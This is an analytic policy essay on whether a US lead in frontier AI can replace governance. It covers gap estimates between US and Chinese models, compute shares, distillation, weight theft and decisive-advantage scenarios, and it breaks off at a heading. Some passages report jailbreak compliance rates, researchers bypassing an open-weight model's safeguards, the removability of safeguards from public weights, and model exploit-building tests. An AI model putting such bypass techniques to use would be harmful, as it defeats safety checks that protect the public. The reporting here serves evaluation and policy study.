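# Whether a Lead in Frontier AI Can Replace Governance in Strategic Competition

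## What a capability lead, governance and substitution mean

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and companies in the United States and China build most of them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Segal puts the number of notable models in 2024 at forty for the United States, fifteen for China and three for Europe. A state has a capability lead when its companies' best model outperforms everyone else's. Analysts usually give the margin in months or as a difference in test scores. Governance measures are the laws, tests, security rules, access limits, agreements and oversight that shape how people build and use AI. Oversight means that people or institutions check what an AI system produces or does and can correct or stop it.

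Two claims about capability leads and governance recur in policy debates. The first is that a state with the best models can do without governance measures, because whoever is ahead will set the terms for everyone else. The second is that a state with weaker models can make up the difference by overseeing and using them better.

In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the White House comes close to claiming that a lead can replace governance. The plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards" and gain the economic and security benefits. According to Segal, middle powers behind the leaders, among them the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, hope that spreading AI through their economies will count for as much as inventing it, or more. Neither position is quite a claim that a lead can replace governance or that governance can replace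 a lead. An ecosystem includes much more than the best model, and a government can spread AI through its economy without overseeing it at all.

### Three kinds of lead

A country can lead in AI models, compute or adoption. It leads in models if it has the most capable one, and by most estimates the American lead is a matter of months. It leads in compute if it has more of the computing power used to train and run models. It leads in adoption if more of its firms, agencies and armed forces use AI well.

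These leads differ considerably in size. In May 2025, by Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work linked AI chips can do together, and China had 15 percent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. The United States thus has about five times China's compute, but its models are only months ahead. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to smuggled chips, data centres outside China and distillation, i.e. training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. In its view, better algorithms multiply the effect of compute but cannot replace it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues instead that withholding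 compute may not keep a rival behind, because the gap between models narrowed while Washington was tightening its chip controls. On either account, a compute lead does not by itself produce a model lead of the same size.

Adoption can grow without any change in who has the best model. GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to generative AI, had 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. These counts show how widely the platform is used but give little evidence of its benefit, because they combine routine office work with military planning.

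China has centred its strategy on adoption. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an American bet on frontier capability and a Chinese bet on cheap, "good enough" models spread through the economy and built into machines. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, suit the Chinese bet. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* points out that they can serve as the "brain" of devices whose makers could not train a frontier model themselves. Anthropic ranks model intelligence above everything else but grants that China could overcome a deficit in it by integrating near-frontier systems faster.

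A state that gets more out of a weaker model may owe its success entirely to quick procurement or good data. This complicates the claim that oversight can make up for weaker models. Any fair test of that claim has to separate the effect of oversight from the effects of procurement and data.

### The jobs governance does

Governance does at least five jobs for a state, and a lead might help with one of them while doing nothing for another.

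- Preventing accidents, in which a system does harm that nobody intended. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, surveyed 362 people, most of them in North America. Respondents believed that loss of control over autonomous systems and rushed decisions, among other risks of military AI, make great-power conflict more likely. This is a record of expert worry and no measure of the risk itself.
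- Preventing misuse, in which someone deliberately turns a model to, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers differ widely here. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals. The figure for the American models in the comparison was 8 percent.
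- Protecting models from theft, whether the thieves copy the trained parameters or open fraudulent accounts and distil the model from its answers.
- Making outputs trustworthy enough to act on. A commander or a health ministry needs to know how often a model is wrong, and on what kind of question. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that developers run themselves or buy from vendors of their own choosing.
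- Reassuring rivals, who may otherwise assume the worst and act on it. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* describes a sequence that starts with "Track 2" dialogues, i.e. unofficial talks between experts, and works towards official confidence-building commitments.

The jobs require different things of a state. A state can learn how often a model fails by testing it in secret, but a secret test does not reassure a rival. Protection against theft directly preserves the lead, while testing before release may shorten it by some weeks.

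Two public bodies come up often in this debate because they test frontier models for governments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it evaluates American and foreign models for national-security risks, works with developers under voluntary agreements and helps industry write voluntary standards. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, studies the risks of advanced AI on behalf of governments and develops and tests ways to reduce them.

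The title of the NIST page uses CAISI's new name, while earlier evaluations use the name CAISI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and that in November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The United States, which has the strongest models, therefore spends much less than Britain on this kind of public checking. Budgets are only a rough guide to governance, though, since American developers also do a great deal of their own testing.

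### Substitutes and complements

A substitute does another thing's job in its absence, as a bus does when the train is not running. A complement raises the other thing's value, as a road does for a car. Whether a lead can replace governance depends on which of these relations holds between them, and two toy formulas make the difference plain:

outcome = aL + bG

outcome = L × G

L is the lead and G is governance, each scored from 0 to 10, and a and b are positive weights that set how much each counts. L is best read as the strength of a state's models relative to everyone else's, with 0 meaning no usable model, because a state that is level with its rival still has a working model.

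When G is 0, the sum aL + bG becomes aL. A state with L = 9 and a = 1 scores 9 and keeps the full value of its models. Governance would have raised the score, but b/a extra points of L can always make up for each missing point of G. The product L × G, however, is 0 for any L, so under that formula even the best model in the world is worth nothing to a state that cannot govern it.

The formulas also differ on who gains most from better governance. In the sum, one more point of G adds b for both leader and follower. In the product, it adds L, so the state with the strongest models gains the most, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a lead could replace governance. The table shows four invented cases, with a and b both set to 1.

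| State | L | G | L + G | L × G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with no governance | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Leader with a little governance | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Follower with moderate governance | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Leader with strong governance | 9 | 8 | 17 | 72 |

Against a leader with G = 1, the follower ties under the sum and is well ahead under the product. Against a leader with G = 8, it would need a governance score of 11 under the sum and 12 under the product, but the scale stops at 10. A follower with weaker models and better oversight can therefore beat a careless leader under either formula, but not one that governs nearly as well as possible. One of the two claims can also be true while the other is false. If the product is closer to the truth, a leader still needs governance, but good oversight can make up for a weaker model, within limits.

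These formulas can aid reasoning but not measurement, because no scale exists for combining a treaty and a security rule into a single value of G. Neither formula allows an outcome below zero, although a powerful model without safeguards could leave a state worse off than having no model. Both treat L and G as independent, but protection against theft helps preserve L, and a slow approval process may reduce it. A lead may also replace governance in some tasks but depend on it in others.

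### Who argues what

Officials who put the lead first make their case most openly in the Pentagon's AI strategy (US Department of War, 2026). Its rule is "speed wins", and it tells commanders to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and calls for the newest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. In terms of the sum, this is a large a and a small b, although the department wants faster adoption as much as faster invention. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick likewise complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" in his department's statement announcing CAISI.

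Developers have used this argument for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg warning the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. The rules would bind the firms that make this argument, which is a reason to check it but does not refute it.

The strongest version of the claim that a lead can replace governance depends on a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for one actor to impose its will on all rivals. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, calls this outlook "breakaway dominance" and doubts that either the United States or China will achieve it. His main precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years. He grants that getting the bomb first was indispensable, but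 argues that arms-control diplomacy ultimately did more to win the Cold War.

Scholars and analysts who prioritize adoption look at where AI is used and who depends on whose systems. Drexel leans this way too, as he thinks cheap Chinese models could outcompete slightly better American ones across much of the world. JPMorganChase judges that the United States is still ahead overall but China is gaining in the areas where a shift is hardest to reverse.

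Safety researchers tend to put governance first, arguing that a more capable model does more damage when it fails or the wrong person gets hold of it. The Federation of American Scientists wants an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund model evaluators, so that developers no longer choose their own.

Anthropic wants a lead because it would make governance easier, without replacing it. When two countries are nearly level in AI, it argues, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set rules, and that talks with China on AI safety go best when the United States has a large advantage.

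However, a lead helps governance only if the leader uses the extra time for it, and the Department of War wants to extend the American lead by moving even faster. A rival that sees the lead growing may also race harder and trust the leader less. Anthropic recommends chip controls and curbs on distillation, but it has a commercial interest in both because it sells frontier models.

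## How large the lead is and how it wears away

Anthropic would like the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China. Recent estimates put the best American models roughly three to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on the tests, the models and the date. To convert test scores into months, analysts combine each model's results on many tests into one number, then look up when the leader's models first reached the follower's current number.

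### From test scores to months

The US government's testing centre publishes the most detailed method. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI (2026) used an approach from psychology called item response theory. Psychologists use it to work out, from one table of right and wrong answers, how able each student is and how hard each exam question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and the tasks in benchmarks, i.e. standard sets of tests, as the questions. It fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to this formula:

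p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The models don't all have to take the same tests, because the formula can estimate a missing result from the others. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on one cyber benchmark this way, from a sample of the tasks.

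The scale is easiest to read in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the formula, the odds equal e^(θ − δ), so a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets its scale so that 200 points triple the odds, and 400 points therefore multiply them by nine. If the weaker model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points better has a 90 percent chance (9 to 1). The same lead raises a 10 percent chance (1 to 9) to 50 percent, but it raises a 99 percent chance only to about 99.9 percent, so it improves the success rate much more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

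DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 13, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. CAISI found that DeepSeek matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted a straight line to the scores of each country's record-setting models, and the Chinese line ran about eight months behind the American one.

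By these figures, the American frontier was rising by nearly 60 points a month. If it had been rising twice as fast, the same 460 points would have amounted to a lead of only four months. A lead measured in months therefore depends on the leader's pace as well as the follower's weakness, and it can stay the same while the capability gap between the two models grows.

### What the estimates are

In November 2025, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the best Chinese model so far. It narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems but trailed American models, even older ones, on multi-step cyber and software tasks. In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek was eight months behind American models. By July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) identified GLM-5.2, released in June by another Beijing company, Z.ai, as the best open-weight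 model. It matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cybersecurity, so it was about six months behind overall and four in cybersecurity.

In the same month, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the gap at a similar four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated company networks that the models had to attack from start to finish. The gap was larger on the longer attacks, though UK AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

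Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, did well on general tests and poorly on cyber ones. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world soon after its release, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI asked it to build working attacks from 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious result an attacker can get. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

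UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models did so in six or seven. This difference in reliability may matter less to an attacker who can try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The simulated network had no defenders, but a real one would, and they might notice the failed attempts. The institutes did not estimate how many months Kimi K3 trails the leading models. Its overall cyber score depended on a single benchmark and was less certain than those of other models.

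The research group Epoch AI keeps its own index of general ability. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI put it at four months for the period from January 2026. The lag was longer in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

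*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate. It uses an Artificial Analysis index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The newest estimate for cybersecurity is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The institute found that Kimi, an October model, performed about as well as Mythos, a June model, on three new simulated networks, and judged that the gap had stayed about the same since July.

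| Published | Source | Follower's model | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, average | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
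| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |
| December 2026 | UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 4 months |

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, and only CAISI draws separate lines for the two countries. The two comparisons are nearly the same now because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. They would differ more if a Chinese company kept its best model closed.

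### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lead depend most on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old American models on the tests that DeepSeek picked for its own technical report, but level with an eight-month-old one on CAISI's tests. CAISI's set included two benchmarks that DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on: a set of abstract puzzles that outsiders have barely seen, and PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, but the two models were within three points of each other on each of three sets of competition mathematics.

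*How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern. Open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. A developer can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to the benchmarks and that this somewhat reduced its wider ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but the larger gap on private tests is consistent with his suspicion.

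Spending limits also affect the result. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and a model allowed more tokens can work on a problem for longer. CAISI gave every model the same weighted number of tokens per task, but the price of a token varies by model. A 100-million-token attack on UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude Opus run. A higher limit does not always change the ranking, though. When UK AISI raised its limit on short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

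Testers may not get the best performance out of the weaker model. UK AISI made no special effort to do so and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models. Small changes can matter. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. A Chinese agency with months to build scaffolding (software that makes a model search, retry and check its work) might get considerably more out of the same weights.

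American models had a different advantage in the government tests, because CAISI ran them with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. The public cannot use them in that state. CAISI's cyber figures therefore describe the lead held by American developers and the agencies they work with, but an ordinary user would find a smaller lead.

Finally, a release date is only a rough guide to when a company had a capability. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This applies in both countries, so the real gap could be longer or shorter. The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered the model as an online service on October 23. Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Raschka uses the later date and gets a lag of 64 days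 at release, while using October 23 would give 52 days.

### The case against CAISI's method

A single number for ability hides differences between domains. CAISI's formula treats each model as better or worse at everything, but Kimi K3 was near the frontier in general and far from it in cyber. The formula also gives five domains equal weight, though a ministry may care about some more than others. In May 2026 the gap was almost zero in mathematics and large in cyber.

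Old tests also become less useful for distinguishing models. When every strong model scores 90 percent or more, as on the competition mathematics tests, most of the remaining information about how they differ comes from a few hard benchmarks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, divides the history of open models into eras and looks at the benchmarks that defined the frontier in each. CAISI instead puts several years of models on one scale, which requires tests from different periods to measure the same thing.

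Outsiders cannot check those benchmarks, because PortBench is useful only while CAISI keeps it private. CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, whose head wants American AI to win. CAISI's margins of error cover only part of the uncertainty. The margin on DeepSeek's score was 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at the pace of the time, but using CAISI's tests instead of DeepSeek's changed the estimate by six months.

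CAISI took some precautions against bias. It chose its tests before seeing any results, ran DeepSeek with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. The independent finding of a longer lag on private tests also supports CAISI's estimate. Eight months is probably a fair estimate of how far DeepSeek trailed on unfamiliar work in spring 2026. The gap can change, and CAISI's next evaluation found a shorter one.

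### How a lead wears away

Raschka's lags at release have stayed between about two and six months since 2024. DeepSeek's R1, which appeared in January 2025, was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The frontier moved a long way in that time, so the stability needs explaining. Suppose that a follower reaches every level of ability d months after the leader, because it learns from what the leader has done:

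follower's ability at time t = leader's ability at time t − d

The lead is then d months however fast the leader moves. If the leader doubles its pace, the gap in points doubles, but the follower still reaches each level d months later. To lengthen its lead in months, the leader would have to slow copying. Two countries doing independent research at the same speed would produce the same pattern, so Raschka's figures do not prove that followers copy. But followers can copy in several ways.

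The oldest way to catch up is to read what others publish. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and developers in both countries build on it. Even when a product's workings are secret, a rival can learn from it that an approach works. Researchers in each country can learn from the other. Moonshot, for example, promised a research paper along with Kimi K3's weights. It is hard to say how many months of catching up any of this accounts for.

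Distillation is more direct and saves the follower much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. ABC News reports that the United States has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", and Anthropic wants Washington to disrupt what it calls distillation attacks. Anthropic is well informed because it can see how customers use its models, but it also has a stake in the issue.

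Distillation may leave a model with uneven abilities, and The Decoder suggested it as an explanation for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. If the stronger model refuses to write attacks for the public, a developer distilling it will collect few examples of them, and the resulting model will be poor at writing them. Tuning to public benchmarks would produce similar unevenness, though, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which of the two took place.

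Once anyone publishes the weights of a comparable model, the leader loses its lead over everyone at once. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that by September anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with strong abilities of the same kind. Using simple techniques, the Anthropic researchers got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison too, but Epoch AI's own test supports the main point. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions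 of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

So defenders had about five months between the announcement and a downloadable equivalent. The time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability is called the adaptation buffer. Nobody can recall a model after its weights are public, as UK AISI points out, and anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards. The release of GLM-5.3 therefore shortened America's lead over small states and criminals as well as over China.

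A follower can also get the leader's chips by smuggling them or renting time on them in another country. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project, a group that studies AI scenarios, includes the chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for Huawei in its estimate of Chinese compute, and forecasts that China will still rely on some smuggling in 2027 and 2028. Extra chips help more slowly than copied answers do, because the follower still has to train a model on them.

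Stealing the leader's model weights would be the fastest way to catch up, giving a rival the model that same day at almost none of the development cost. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as a rival could take it overnight. Citing a 2024 study by the think tank RAND, he judges that American developers are not on track to secure their models against a state and would probably need help to do so. This is evidence that developers are vulnerable, but not that a state has taken a frontier model. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model widely, and would soon fall behind again unless it could repeat the theft or improve the model on its own.

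### The lead in compute

Parrack regards compute as America's real advantage because data centres are physical and cannot be downloaded. He estimates the advantage at about nine to one and calls it a lead of several years, compared with a few months in research and development.

Nine to one is at the high end of the available figures. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the United States has 77 percent of total compute and China 12 percent, a ratio of 6.4 to one. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, or roughly seven to one. Segal's shares of GPU cluster performance give five to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio of total calculations per second at ten to one and rising. The ratio depends on the date and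 on whether the count includes Huawei's own chips, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but the United States is far ahead in all of these counts.

RAND notes that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with a tenth of the compute can concentrate it on a few training runs and stay within months of the leader. In RAND's view, the shortage instead leaves China with less compute for serving users, trying out different approaches, supporting several strong companies and selling AI services abroad. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan likewise described Chinese developers as short of compute and their models as several months or more behind.

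This may explain why a prediction about the model gap has not clearly come true. In July 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expected the gap to widen if technical trends continued and chip controls increasingly constrained China. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap has since risen from three months to four, but UK AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities has fallen, and CAISI's latest general comparison found a smaller gap than its previous one. A chip shortage could still widen the gap later, as developers use more compute for research itself.

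Parrack illustrates the advantage with an example in which China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China used half a unit for research and the United States matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI across its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5. But this calculation treats the United States as one developer. If four American companies each matched the Chinese effort, 7 units would remain, or 14 times China's amount. Parrack also considers the possibility that China could pool its compute when the United States could not, and he puts a leading American company's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one.

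A compute lead can also wear away, though not by copying. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth were steady, about 60 percent of all capacity would be less than a year old. The United States has to keep buying chips at this pace to stay nine times ahead, and a rival that found a large new supply of chips could change the ratio within a year or two.

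## When a lead could be decisive

A lead of three to eight months seems too short to settle a contest between great powers. Some analysts think it could do so anyway, if the state that is ahead at the right moment gains a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, quotes Bostrom's standard as "complete world domination" in a letter that appears in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*

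The argument has four steps. A state starts with a small lead. The lead grows, either because AI speeds up research on AI itself or because a model crosses some threshold of ability. The larger lead produces a weapon or a plan that the rival cannot answer. The rival then gives in.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this argument to the race with China in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that rapid progress could turn even a small initial lead into a decisive one, according to *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026). He also expects superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any human, to find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, according to Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025).

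In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Jim Mitre of RAND warned the US Senate that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most mental work, might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His testimony was based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He asked the senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Such a model might find so many holes in an enemy's networks that a single cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to strike back. Mitre presents this as a possibility to plan for. He also points out that in military history, adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it first.

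### What the weaker side has reason to do

Pruet and colleagues distinguish three ways AI might improve as a country puts more resources into it. The gains could be gradual, as with most technologies. They could be abrupt, so that a little more computing power brings a decisive new ability. Or they could be uneven, with extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity.

To show why this matters, they imagine two countries. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If gains are gradual, the weaker country loses by attacking and can tolerate the results of waiting. If gains are abrupt, waiting may be worse for it than a war.

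We can write the weaker country's choice as a simple condition. An attack pays if

s × p × D > C

where p is the chance that the leader's AI will do serious harm to the weaker country's position, D is the size of that harm, s is the chance that an attack prevents it, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Suppose that C is 30 and s is one half. With gradual gains, falling behind might certainly happen but cost only 10, so an attack would save 5 and cost 30. With abrupt gains, the harm might be 100. A country that was sure of this would attack, because it would expect to save 50. A country that thought it 40 percent likely would expect to save only 20 and would wait. The break-even point is 60 percent.

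The weaker country therefore acts on its beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller thinks that leaders' expectations matter more for stability than how close anyone actually is to AGI. A RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives this some support. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would have required bypassing normal government procedures. So a claim that the leading country is about to win permanently, made to raise money or support at home, could increase the risk of an attack even if it is false.

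If the leader's gains are uneven, the weaker country's best move depends on where the leader excels. If the leader has become very good at breaking into networks, the weaker country can disconnect its most important systems and repair the rest, which is less damaging than a war. If the leader excels at finding submarines instead, the situation is closer to the abrupt case. The weaker country may find it hard to tell from outside which has happened.

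### A trap that closes at move five

Models that improve smoothly can have abrupt effects. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with planning depth, the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably work out. Some military situations contain traps, where a move looks good for a while and turns out badly only later. A side that cannot plan far enough ahead to recognize these traps will fall into them.

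Suppose an army can bring in supplies through one large port or two small ones. The large port delivers 2 units per move and the small ports together deliver 1. The enemy is preparing to block the large port at move five, which will destroy 20 units of ships and stores and stop all further deliveries there.

| Moves the army sees ahead | Total with the large port | Total with the small ports | The army's choice |
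|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | Large port |
| 5 | −12 | 5 | Small ports |
| 6 | −12 | 6 | Small ports |

An army that sees four moves ahead chooses the large port, and an enemy that sees six knows this and can build its plan on that choice. The army would have made the same mistake if it had seen only two moves ahead, but would have avoided it if it had seen five. The enemy would gain nothing more from this trap by seeing ten moves ahead instead of six, although it could set deeper traps. The trap works when the enemy sees far enough ahead to set it and the army doesn't see far enough to avoid it, so a small improvement in a model can be enough to change the outcome.

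War is less predictable than this example. The enemy must guess correctly how the army will respond at each stage, and the army has reason to make that difficult. If the enemy predicts each of five moves with 90 percent accuracy, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole sequence right 59 percent of the time. At 80 percent accuracy, it succeeds about a third of the time. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, notes that if a general privately tosses a coin to choose a line of attack, no machine can predict the choice better than chance until the order goes out. An army can also protect itself against traps it hasn't foreseen by following a rule of thumb, such as never depending on a single port.

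### Whether a small lead grows

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes two views on whether a lead of a few months would last long enough for a state to exploit it. The first is that rivals would invest and imitate, eroding an early lead in AGI as they have eroded leads in other technologies. The second is that AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that would let the leader make its lead permanent.

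The evidence on current models is mixed. Pruet and colleagues observe that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so the first developer to reach one threshold will probably be the first to reach several, which helps the leader. But the measured American lead over China has stayed at months through several generations of models, and Wang expects Chinese developers to follow closely even if an American company builds superintelligence. He argues that the United States will probably be unable to keep the technology to itself unless the advantage is immediately decisive.

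Asia Society similarly argues that AI development is continuous, unlike a race with a finish line, and that no single level of ability would make a state all-powerful. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos model, which many people took as proof of an American lead in cyber capabilities. New benchmarks soon showed that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was about as good.

The absence of a finish line does not rule out a decisive advantage, though, because a state could win a war during a temporary lead. What counts is how long it would have a weapon that its rival could not answer:

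window = d + c − b

Here the rival reaches the same level of AI d months after the leader and then needs c months to build a defence, while the leader needs b months to turn its AI into a working weapon. With a six-month lead and a defence that takes another six months, the window is zero if the weapon requires new factories and a year of production, and eleven months if it is software that the leader can finish in a month. The rival may also start on a defence before its own AI catches up, especially if the defence is simple, which would shrink the window.

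This makes cyberattacks the most plausible wonder weapon. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that AGI would be most likely to outperform people at cyberattacks, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons, no attack had disabled a whole society, and no hacker can reliably get into a system that isn't connected to a network. His point about disconnected systems still holds, but the record of human hackers is a weaker guide now than when he wrote in November 2025, before Mythos appeared.

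### Nuclear retaliation

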